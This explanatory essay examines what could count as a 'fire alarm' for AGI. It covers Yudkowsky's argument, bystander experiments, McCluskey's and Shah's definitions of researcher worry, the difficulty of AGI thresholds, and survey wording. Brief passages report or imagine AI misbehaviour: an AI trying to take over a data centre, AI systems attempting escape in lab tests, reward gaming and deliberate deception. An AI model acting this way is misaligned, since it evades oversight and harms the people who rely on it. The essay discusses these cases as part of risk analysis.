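# What would count as a fire alarm for advanced AI, and why the threshold is hard to define

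## What a fire alarm does, and why AI is said to lack one

In writing about AI safety, a "fire alarm" is an event that makes most AI researchers clearly more worried about advanced AI and makes it socially safe for them to say so. The metaphor comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In his October 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", he argued that no such event would come. MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

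The alarm would signal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Many who discuss such an alarm think AGI could pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's future.

Yudkowsky built the argument on an old finding in social psychology about people who sit still while a room fills with smoke.

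### The smoke experiment

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, the psychologists Latané and Darley (1968) asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, they let in white smoke through a wall vent until it filled the room, and watched through a one-way mirror, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. Some subjects sat alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and others sat in groups of three real subjects, none of whom knew the smoke was coming.

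Seventy-five percent of the people who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with the two actors. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups of three real subjects (38%). The other five groups stayed put, even when the smoke made them cough.

The 38% isn't directly comparable with the other two figures, because it counts groups and they count people. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting and ignored one another, at least one would report in 1 − 0.25³ of cases, or about 98%. A group rate of 38% implies that each person had only about a 15% chance, if the three acted independently. That estimate is rough, because there were only eight groups. It suggests that a subject among other real subjects was hardly more likely to report than one sitting between two actors, even though nobody had told the real subjects to look calm.

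In an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky gave the two standard explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will step forward. The other is pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group hides a doubt or fear and takes the others' calm as evidence that they have none. The 2017 essay relies on pluralistic ignorance. A student who does not want to look panicky over nothing keeps a straight face while he glances at the others to see how they are reacting. He sees two more straight faces, because the other students are doing the same thing, and concludes that it is probably nothing. His conclusion would be fair if the others were as calm as they looked.

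The smoke study cannot cleanly separate these explanations, since a subject beside two passive strangers may also have thought that reporting the smoke was as much their job as his. Latané and Darley themselves cited both diffusion of responsibility and the inhibiting presence of other people, according to *Bystander Effect*, from the reproducible-research project FORRT. It also finds that later replications support the general effect, though its strength varies with the circumstances. The distinction matters for the metaphor because an alarm removes the fear of looking foolish but does not determine whose job it is to call the fire brigade.

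### Why an alarm moves people more than smoke

The students lacked common knowledge. Philosophers distinguish this from mutual knowledge, where everyone knows something but may not know whether the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class whose students each arrive knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think he is the only one who knows. If one of them then says out loud that the instructor will be late, this becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A later edition of the encyclopedia credits David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* with the first full philosophical analysis of the idea.

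The smoke was common knowledge, since three people in a small room could all see it and could see each other seeing it. But they lacked common knowledge of what it meant, including whether this was an emergency and whether a sensible person would now get up. A fire alarm supplies that knowledge because the people in a building have settled in advance, through rules and drills, that the bell means leave. When it rings, each of them knows that the others know this, and nobody loses face by walking out.

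The alarm has this effect even though it is rather poor evidence of fire. Yudkowsky could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was an actual fire. Smoke from under a door is much better evidence, yet people who hesitate when they see smoke will leave when they hear an alarm.

A small calculation makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the probability of a fire, *L* the loss to someone who stays in one, *c* the bother of leaving, and *s* the embarrassment of being the only one to leave. A person goes when

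*pL* > *c* + *s*.

In an invented example, *L* is 1,000 and *c* is 5. When someone sees smoke in company, *p* is 10% and *s* is 200. He stays, because *pL* is 100 and *c + s* is 205. If he sees the same smoke alone, *s* drops to zero and he leaves, because 100 is more than 5. When the alarm rings, *p* might be only 1%, a tenth of what it was with the smoke, but *s* is again zero, so he leaves because 10 is still more than 5.

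Yudkowsky thinks that people who hesitate when they see smoke are mainly unsure how others would react, though they believe they are unsure whether there is a fire. If doubt about the fire held them back, they would hesitate more at an alarm than at smoke, because an alarm is weaker evidence of fire.

### Yudkowsky's claim about AGI

The target of the essay was a proposal Yudkowsky had met now and then: AGI is so far away that nobody can do useful safety work on it yet, so the work should start later. "Later", he pointed out, must mean after some event from which everyone will learn that AGI is coming. His case against relying on such an event goes roughly like this:

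1. Every sign of AGI, short of AGI itself, will be open to argument.
2. A sign that is open to argument will not create common knowledge that AGI is near and that it is time to act.
3. Anyone who waits for that common knowledge will therefore go on feeling unsure, and go on waiting, until it is too late to help much.
4. So waiting for a sign is a bad plan, and people should act on the smoke.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the signs will stay arguable. One reason he gives is a selection effect. The impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so when a program wins at chess or Go, a sceptic can reply that the game was easier than it looked.

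Another reason is that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed project knows, but most researchers estimate it from what they themselves know. Even the best-informed people can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and the brothers flew two years later. According to Yudkowsky, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

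Two hand-picked cases cannot establish how often experts miss a breakthrough that is close. Yudkowsky grants that plenty of people said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but he argues that the forecast feels the same to the person making it either way. Similarly, someone rolling a die until a six comes up correctly expects to need six more rolls, both at the start and just before the roll that produces the six. If progress towards AGI is anything like that, careful forecasters could reach the last step without having seen any reason to change their estimate.

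Yudkowsky also noted that leading researchers had written that they would believe AGI was imminent when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their work stopped feeling so difficult, or when an AI seemed clever in ways that still struck them as magical. He thought these conditions would be met only when AGI had more or less arrived. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies do not pay well for what a graduate student can do in a week. He expected sceptics to still be objecting, when AGI was very close, that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation with a human. Few people would press that objection now, and researchers still disagree about how close AGI is, which supports his view.

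Yudkowsky's story about a conference panel carries less weight, since he was part of the argument he describes, but it illustrates his complaint. The panellists had mostly been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, panellists tentatively suggested a robot putting away the dishes without breaking them and a program scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. He concluded that their confidence that AGI was distant had not come from any model of progress, because people with such a model would have had answers ready.

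Yudkowsky expects some evidence before AGI arrives, and he explicitly rejects the contrary reading that his essay's title invites. He reports that one of those game-playing programs changed his own views. But he rules out an "unmistakable sign" that "everyone knows and agrees on" before AGI is actually running. A mass panic would not refute him, because an alarm in his sense has to be a sign of AGI as well as make it acceptable to react. He allows that a panic might happen, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, but expects it to have no real connection with how near AGI is.

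He suggests a test for readers who feel they are just waiting for better evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and this seems too uncertain to act on. Imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same odds and agrees on the right policy for those odds. If acting suddenly feels much easier, the timing of AGI was not what was bothering you.

The advice not to wait for an alarm can hold even if the prediction that none will come is wrong. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people who know that aliens will land in thirty years start preparing today. And if an alarm did ring and everyone agreed on what to do, safety work would probably no longer be short of people, so those who had waited would have missed the period when they could have helped most. Someone could also accept that no alarm is coming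 but be less troubled by it, as Grace (2021) is, on the ground that alarms are seldom how people escape dangers.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an entry on a reference site written by specialists and volunteers, distinguishes a "fire alarm" from a "warning shot", though people often use the terms interchangeably. A fire alarm is about capability, and typically nobody gets hurt. The entry's example is an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. Without that agreement, the medal would be one more sign whose meaning people could dispute.

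A warning shot is an event in which an AI system does harm, or nearly does, and so shows on a small scale what a worse system could do. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of an AI of human-level intelligence that tries to take over a data centre before somebody stops it. Some writers reserve the term for disasters such as mass death. The same entry also counts the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a warning shot from another field. That accident marked a turn in American opinion.

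Whether a warning shot works as a fire alarm depends on how people respond to it, and Yudkowsky does not expect them to respond well. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares point to AI systems that had already tried to escape in laboratory tests. They write that the world's response was more or less "a collective shrug". The attempts were rare, the set-ups were contrived, and the developers had every incentive to play them down. Yudkowsky and Soares think experts will never agree on what any single observation means.

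They are hardly more hopeful about a real catastrophe. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with an AI's help, the companies could say that the problem was who had used the AI, and that they now had to quickly build an AI to defend against pandemics.

Early alarms may also undermine later ones. *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of the supplement, describes a pattern named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. The most easily alarmed person speaks up too soon and is rightly dismissed, and afterwards nobody can easily raise the matter again, even when the technology has advanced enough to justify the fear. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2017 argument, but the conclusion is slightly softer. He wrote then that there would be no fire alarm, "Period", while he and Soares now write that there "isn't necessarily going to be a clear alarm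 later".

A sign that everyone knows and agrees on is a very high bar. Taken literally, even an office fire bell fails to meet it, since someone usually stays at their desk. Checking the prediction against events requires a looser standard, and the proposed standards differ considerably. Peter McCluskey, in *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* (2021), asked roughly for something that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than the author Brian Christian then sounded. In the post *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a warning shot succeeds only if it leads to effective action. An event could pass one of these tests and fail the other, since researchers can sound frightened while nothing happens, and a government can act while most researchers remain calm. No one can say whether the alarm has rung, or ever could, without first deciding what an event would have to do to count.

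## Defining the alarm by how worried researchers are

In *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, published on 23 December 2021, Peter McCluskey of the Bayesian Investor Blog asked whether people would get any further warning before AI passed human levels at general-purpose tasks, with enough risk that researchers ought to take precautions. He admitted that he had made no useful progress in specifying what level of general intelligence he meant, so he based his rough definition of a fire alarm on researchers' reactions instead of AI capabilities. An event counts if it causes nine in ten researchers in the field to sound more worried than Brian Christian did when McCluskey was writing.

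An advantage of this definition is that people who disagree about what AGI is can still agree that a researcher sounds frightened. But anything frightening enough would count. Even the Hollywood panic that Yudkowsky ruled out would satisfy McCluskey's wording if enough researchers joined in. McCluskey probably meant something narrower, since he gives separate odds of a valid alarm and a false one for some of his scenarios, but his definition doesn't distinguish the two.

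### "Sound", "AI researchers" and "90%"

McCluskey's word "sound" bases the definition on how worried researchers sound in public, as distinct from what they privately believe. That suits the metaphor, because an alarm removes the embarrassment of reacting. An event could meet the definition without changing anyone's private opinion if it led people who were already afraid to say so. An event that frightened every researcher would not meet the definition if they all kept quiet about it.

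Another practical problem is that most researchers never say anything in public about the dangers of advanced AI. If silent researchers count as calm, the share who sound worried can't reach 90% until nearly the whole field has spoken up. If they don't count, the result depends on the people who like giving interviews. Asking everybody would avoid this, but it would measure what researchers say when asked, which may differ from what they would volunteer in front of colleagues.

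McCluskey does not say who counts as an AI researcher. The term could cover only the few hundred people building the largest models, or everyone who has published a machine-learning paper, and these groups could easily differ in how worried they sound. The 90% threshold, at least, is definite. It allows for some holdouts, so it is easier to meet than Yudkowsky's sign that everyone "knows and agrees on", but it still requires far more than a bare majority.

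### How worried Brian Christian sounded

Christian is an American author who studied computer science and philosophy. His 2020 book *The Alignment Problem* is about how hard it is to get machine-learning systems to do what people want. In McCluskey's definition, Christian's name links to a review of the book that McCluskey had posted eight months earlier, also called *The Alignment Problem* (2021). The review is the best guide to what McCluskey had in mind, but in it he wrote that most of the book "carefully avoids alarmist or emotional tones" and that it was hard to tell whether Christian had an opinion on how serious the threat was. McCluskey guessed that Christian thought it was serious enough to write a book about. Christian reports that a "growing chorus" in the field fears the end of the world, but doesn't say whether he shares that fear.

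He was more forthcoming in March 2021, in episode #92 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Wiblin and Harris 2021). Robert Wiblin, the host, asked how worried he was compared with the median AI researcher, which is almost exactly the comparison that McCluskey's definition needs. Christian didn't answer directly. He said he found it hard to separate his own optimistic temperament from an evaluation of the facts, then listed good news. Research groups and grants devoted to AI safety had sprung up since about 2016. Some experiments had surprised the people running them by working, including one in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip just by choosing which of two movements looked more like one. He described his concerns as "more hypothetical". He wondered whether companies would still care about safety once they had products to sell, but was "cautiously optimistic" about that.

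Other answers were more pessimistic. Christian thinks of climate change and inequality as alignment problems, in which a society picks a measurable goal such as GDP and pursues it at the expense of whatever the measure leaves out. He said the world's failure to solve these problems was part of why he was pessimistic about AI safety. He expected to have to worry about AI systems that deliberately deceive people, though only after a long period of systems that say whatever works. He also estimated that the tools for looking inside AI models were about five years behind the most capable models.

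Christian disagreed with both MIRI and the sceptics. Wiblin described several views common at MIRI, including that AI may improve very suddenly and that nobody can make current methods safe as they become more powerful. Christian shared none of them, but the stakes were so high that he wanted several hundred people working on the possibility that they were right, instead of about 25. He was harsher about the sceptics, who he thought had been moving the goalposts. Some had said to call them when AI could work out what a pronoun refers to. By 2021 it could, and Christian asked whether he could call them now. Yudkowsky's panellists had named the same task as one that AI would not manage within two years.

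Christian said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had pulled the fire alarm on long-term existential risks, and that Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* had pulled another on the ethics of machine learning. His own book was about what people do after someone pulls the alarm. So McCluskey's benchmark for a future alarm was a man who thought others had already sounded it, though Christian was using the phrase more loosely, to mean a loud warning that some people act on.

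He took the danger seriously, but he thought that researchers were making progress and did not expect a sudden disaster, which amounts to moderate worry. Someone could sound more worried than that without sounding very worried, so the 90% requirement is what makes McCluskey's definition hard to meet.

### What a named person is good for

A person is a concrete benchmark for worry. A reader in December 2021 could play the podcast and hear what level of worry McCluskey meant, whereas "6 out of 10" means different things to different people. Christian was also a sensible choice because he was only moderately worried. If McCluskey had chosen Yudkowsky, the alarm would have required nearly the whole field to sound more worried than one of its most worried members.

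But readers judge the same person's level of worry differently. McCluskey found it hard to tell how worried Christian was, while Chestnut (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, read the same book as arguing that we are not ready to entrust our fates to our models or to the AI built on them, which sounds like a warning.

They may also disagree about what he is worried about. Christian's June 2021 appearance on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast covered topics including how governments and companies use machine learning, how to regulate algorithms, and how AI reflects inequality, according to *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley. Christian deliberately treats biased parole software and runaway superintelligence as parts of the same problem, and his book opens with present-day failures to lead readers gently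 towards the larger ones. This makes the book persuasive, but hard to use as a measure of worry. McCluskey's definition leaves unclear whether to count a researcher who is furious about biased parole scores but thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, even though she might well sound more worried than Christian.

The other problem is that people's level of worry changes. In April 2024, Hamilton asked Brian Christian whether he had become more or less worried (*The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, 2024). Again he didn't say directly, and he sounds much as he did in 2021, with different examples. He called the pace of technical development "relentless" and was encouraged that governments were setting up AI safety institutes. He said the methods companies used to align their chatbots had worked better than he would have imagined a couple of years before, but that nobody knew how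 well they would work on more capable models.

Christian's job has changed more than his tone. He began a doctorate at Oxford in 2023. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) examined reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. He found that some of them encode biases against certain groups of people, and warned that these biases could spread to chatbots that millions of people use. According to his website, he became a research fellow at CHAI in 2026, so he is now one of the AI researchers whose worry he was supposed to measure.

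Strictly, none of this matters, because McCluskey wrote "currently" and so fixed the level at December 2021. His definition sets a reference level, which is the amount of worry that researchers must exceed, fixed either by how worried a named person was at a given date or by a survey answer. The date keeps the level from changing but doesn't make it easier to recover, because anyone who applies the definition now has to reconstruct it from a book and a few interviews, all from before that December. People who forget the date will use Christian's present level of worry instead.

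### Shah's alternative: ask what researchers agree with

Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at CHAI, had already written a more exact test. In July 2020 the research organisation Ought held a competition to see whether other people could predict how Shah would change his mind on a question of his own: when will a majority of AGI researchers agree with safety concerns? Shah specified the question like this. Take the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia. Suppose that every year he talks to all of them and answers three questions about each:

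1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Does this person broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
3. Does this person agree that at least one of those concerns is unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until somebody solves it?

He then divides the number of researchers who answered yes to all three questions by the number who answered yes to question 1. There is a majority when this fraction reaches 0.5.

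For question 2, Shah would have looked in 2020 for an understanding of reward gaming, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of value learning. Reward gaming is when a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to call for the same steps, such as acquiring resources. Value learning means getting a machine to work out what people want. Shah wanted to exclude the many people who would say that safety matters only because one should be careful with any important technology.

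Shah asked because researchers' views influence companies and governments. A company will use a safer but more expensive technique only if its decision-makers believe the danger is real, and they listen to their senior researchers. A government considering regulation will probably defer to prestigious experts as well. He thought it might be enough to convince the AGI researchers alone, since a company that knows it can build AGI will ignore anyone who says it can't.

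This replaces McCluskey's comparison of tone with a conversation about content, and it hardly measures worry at all. One commenter thought most AGI researchers would happily agree to fix the problems first, because they expected the problems to be fixed in the time available anyway. Such a researcher would get three yeses without being worried, while one who is terrified but can't explain instrumental convergence would get a no.

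Another commenter found a weakness in the third question too. "Build superintelligent AGI" could cover anything from basic theory to the last stage of training a working system. If it covers basic theory, almost nobody doing AGI work will say yes, since they would be admitting that their own work is irresponsible. If it covers only the last stage, the commenter hoped that well over half would agree already. Shah said he meant the last stage. That makes it easy to say yes, because a researcher can always put the stopping point later than her current work.

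### Shah's forecast, and the quarrel over who counts

Shah spent about thirty minutes on his first forecast. He gave a 25% chance that the majority would never come about, either because no significant warning shot would arrive before superintelligence (10%) or because too few researchers would change their minds (15%). He added another 10% for cases such as AGI not arriving before 2100, which put 35% on "after 2100 or never". His median of about 20 years assumed that the majority would come about at some point. Without that assumption, he gave roughly 35% to the first 20 years and 30% to the rest of the century, so his probability reached 50% only after 2040.

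After a few hours of argument in the comments, he raised his probability that a majority already agreed from 0.1%, which he now called far too confident, to 3%. He also raised his probability for "after 2100 or never" from 35% to 40%. Ought described the result as a bit more optimistic and more uncertain, but the optimism applies only to the near future, since he now thought a majority by 2100 was less likely.

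Much of the argument was over question 1. Some commenters thought that counting only AGI researchers would remove most of the mainstream field, including many of the famous sceptics, so the majority might already exist. Another pointed out that agreement depended heavily on research area. Many scientists at labs that relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, agreed with safety concerns, while most language researchers did not even understand them. Among the 100 most-cited language researchers, he recognised one who was probably sympathetic, and he found about the same in computer vision. But language models might well turn into AGI, in which case their builders belonged in the count. Shah agreed that they did, and said he had not considered this before.

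The result depends heavily on whose work counts as AGI-related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 2,000 work on reinforcement learning and 120 of them get three yeses. If only they do AGI-related work, the fraction is 120/200, or 60%, which is a majority. If another 600 people who work on language and vision also count, and 30 of them get three yeses, the fraction falls to 150/800, or about 19%, though nobody has changed their mind. The fraction could also fall over time if progress in a field full of unworried people made their work relevant to AGI, in which case a technical advance that ought to alarm people would lower the measure of alarm.

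### Level rules and change rules

Shah's test is a level rule. It depends only on how many researchers there are whose worry is above a reference level, so it doesn't require an event. The description of an alarm as making most researchers "clearly more worried" is a change rule, because it depends on how many are more worried than they were before. McCluskey's definition is also a level rule, but it includes the word "causes".

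Suppose 100 researchers each voice a level of worry from 0 to 10. Forty are at 3, forty at 5 and twenty at 8. After some event, those at 3 move to 4, those at 5 move to 7, and those at 8 stay where they are. Average worry rises from 4.8 to 6. Whether these changes count as a fire alarm depends on the rule used to define one.

| Rule | Researchers who meet it after the event | Does the event pass? |
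|---|---|---|
| At least half are more worried than before | 80% | Yes |
| At least 90% are more worried than before | 80% | No |
| At least half are more worried by two points or more | 40% | No |
| At least half are above a reference level of 6 | 60% | Yes |
| At least 90% are above a reference level of 6 | 60% | No |
| At least 90% are above a reference level of 3.5 | 100% | Yes |
| At least half are above the reference person, who has moved from 6 to 7.5 | 20% | No |

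In the last row, the yardstick is a person's level of worry, with no fixed date. The event worried that person as well as the researchers, so it seems to have failed as an alarm, although 80 of the 100 researchers are more worried than they were. The two rows above that use McCluskey's rule with different guesses about how worried Christian sounded in 2021. A listener who heard cautious optimism might put him at 3.5, and one who heard a warning might put him at 6. They could agree about how worried each researcher was and still disagree about whether the alarm had rung.

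Another weakness of a level rule is that slow drift can satisfy it without any event that alerts people. Suppose the 3s and the 5s each become half a point more worried every year. Soon after the second year, the 5s pass 6, and a majority of the field is above the reference level. Soon after the sixth year, the 3s pass it too, and everyone is above it. The level can even rise without anyone becoming more worried, if calm researchers retire and worried ones replace them. One of Shah's commenters suggested that younger researchers were more likely to have safety concerns, and Shah said this was new to him.

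The word "causes" in McCluskey's definition seems meant to rule out gradual drift, but it is hard to make it work. On a strict reading, the event must itself push 90% of researchers past the reference level. In the example, twenty researchers were above 6 before anything happened, so an event could push at most the other eighty past it. Once more than a tenth of the field already sounds more worried than the reference person, no event can meet the strict definition. Christian was not setting a high bar in December 2021, and if more than a tenth of researchers already sounded more worried than he did, no event could have met the strict definition even when McCluskey proposed it. On a looser reading, the event only has to bring the total to 90%. The total could then drift up to 89% over ten years, and a mildly worrying conference talk that added the last percentage point would count as the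 fire alarm for AGI.

Change rules go wrong at both ends of the scale. If all 100 researchers move from 0 to 1, the rule is met even though nobody is very worried. Near the top, the rule becomes nearly impossible to meet. Suppose years of bad news have left 60 researchers at 10 and 40 at 7, and then a dreadful event moves all the 7s to 10. The whole field is now as worried as the scale allows, but only 40% became more worried, so a majority rule is not met. A scale without a top would not help much, because people who are already very worried have usually been expecting something dreadful, and when it comes they can reasonably say they learned little from it.

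The sensible fix is to require both a rise in worry and a high level of worry within a fixed period. For example, an event might count as an alarm if, within six months, at least half of researchers have become more worried by at least one point and at least half are above a dated reference level. The event in the earlier example passes, because 80% of researchers meet the first condition and 60% meet the second. A slow rise in worry fails, because nobody gains a full point in six months. The field that was already terrified also fails, which seems right, since hardly anyone was left to alert. But to apply this test, somebody would need to have surveyed the same researchers shortly before the event, without knowing it was coming.

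## Why general intelligence is hard to use as a threshold

McCluskey counted worried researchers because, he admitted, he could not say what level of general intelligence ought to worry them. Others who try to name a level have the same difficulty. A system scores differently on each kind of task, but a threshold needs one number. There are several sensible ways to combine the scores, and one can put a system above the threshold while another puts it below.

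### One machine, five verdicts

On a scale where 100 is human level, a hypothetical AI might score 160 at coding, 180 at mathematics, 120 at persuasion, 60 at long projects and 40 at learning new tasks.

| Rule | Result | Human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 112 | Yes |
| Most domains at 100 or above | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores, take the fifth root) | 96 | No |
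| Average, counting any score above 100 as 100 | 80 | No |
| Lowest score | 40 | No |

The plain average lets a high score in mathematics offset a low score in learning. That suits an employer who can give the machine only the work it is good at, but not one who wants it to replace a whole person. The capped average counts any score above 100 as 100, so it reaches 100 only when every domain scores at least 100.

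Judged by their lowest score, most people would probably fail this test of human-level intelligence. If 100 is the median person's score in each of the five domains, and the abilities are unrelated, only one person in 32 would score at least 100 in all five. Real abilities tend to be correlated, which raises that share, but probably not to half.

Even with a rule in place, somebody still has to choose the domains and their weights, and the same machine can pass or fail depending on those choices. If long projects and learning each get 30% of the weight and the other three domains split the rest equally, the machine's average drops from 112 to 91. Somebody who weights all domains equally but thinks "long projects" is three separate skills, and scores the machine at 60 on each, gets an average of 97.

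The meaning of a score of 100 also depends on which humans are the baseline. A score of 160 at coding against the average adult, who cannot code, might be 70 against a professional programmer. The physicist Anthony Aguirre criticizes the phrase "human-level AI" because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) adds that the phrase leaves no obvious place for abilities in which machines are already superhuman.

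Real systems also have uneven abilities. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best ones now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from only seconds in 2023. Yet GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, though it may take them days.

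The same paper gives two figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, but in August they completed only 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. Depending on which figure they use, people could conclude that AI has mostly taken over research at Anthropic or that it mostly hasn't.

### What the definitions in use would call today's systems

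The strictest common definition comes from a series of surveys that began in 2016. The latest is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, not what people adopt. Because it covers "every task", this definition is a lowest-score rule with an added cost requirement. GPT-6 fails it on the debugging tasks alone, and the definition also covers physical work such as plumbing.

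OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The word "most" means a machine could qualify without being able to do every job. But the definition doesn't specify whether to measure work by occupations, hours or wages, and a machine that did most office work and no physical work might qualify by one measure but not another.

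Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided a single threshold in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They graded systems by performance, from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) up to "superhuman", and separately by whether they are narrow or general. A system earned a grade by reaching it on most of a wide range of mental tasks. They classed the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI", so by their definition a form of AGI has existed for at least three years, and the open question is which level it has reached. These levels are a sensible way to describe progress, but somebody still has to decide which one should set off the alarm.

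*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, instead gives a single number. It compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, such as reasoning, memory and speed, each worth at most 10%. This is the capped average from the example, on which the invented machine scored 80. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. A percentage makes progress easy to see, but it can mislead people about how much work remains. A system at 90% might lack only memory, and nobody knows whether adding it would take one year or twenty.

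Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above top human level. In March 2025 he wrote that autonomy was lagging and AI companies were spending heavily to fix that. His standard is far above an ordinary person's ability, and GPT-6 does not obviously meet it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a newer and equally demanding threshold, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected this in 2050, assuming that it happens before 2100.

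Depending on the definition, the same systems can count as low-level AGI, more than halfway to AGI, or decades away from it. People who cite forecasts often overlook these differences. Aguirre acknowledges them by adding "by some definition" when he reports that company leaders and forecasters expect AGI within a few years.

### How the wording moves the date

The AI Impacts surveys demonstrate this more clearly because they put two similar definitions to different random groups of researchers. Some estimated when HLMI would arrive, and others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042. For all occupations, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

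The gap is as old as the surveys. The first three rows below come from Grace and colleagues, and the last from Portfolio.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of automating all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do all or nearly all occupations, so the second date should fall at or just after the first.

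Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap between the answers to the two questions. If researchers understood both questions to describe the same event, the gap comes from how the questions were asked. But only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had also first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. These earlier questions may be the main cause. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate is thinking about what machines do worst, while "every task" may suggest, more vaguely, a machine that is good at most things.

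Yudkowsky explained the same gap in the 2016 results less charitably. He thought that people who have to give an estimate they cannot make choose an answer they sense will sound respectable. His explanation and the one about question order could both be true, and either would mean that the dates are less informative than they appear.

Forecasts also depend on how a survey asks for the odds, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, researchers who were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 50% likely put it 17 years away. Those who were asked how likely it was by certain years gave answers that implied 34 years.

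These differences make it hard to set an alarm to ring a fixed time ahead. An alarm set for ten years before the even-chance date would ring in 2032 under one wording and in 2088 under the other. The dates under the two wordings can also move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 28 years later. Someone following only the HLMI date would have concluded that little had happened, while someone following only the other would have concluded that researchers had become much more relaxed.

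The gap is far smaller at a 10% chance than at even odds. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a difference of ten years instead of 69. The wording therefore matters less to someone who thinks a 10% chance justifies precautions than to someone waiting for even odds.

### The quarrel over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman told a news conference that when people look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he finished with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials, and Brockman has a commercial interest in people believing it because his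 company sells the model.

The central figure in the argument came from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The test puts an AI into an unfamiliar game-like world without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the goal. It therefore measures how well an AI learns new tasks, which is where the invented machine was weakest. Human testers solve essentially all of these worlds.

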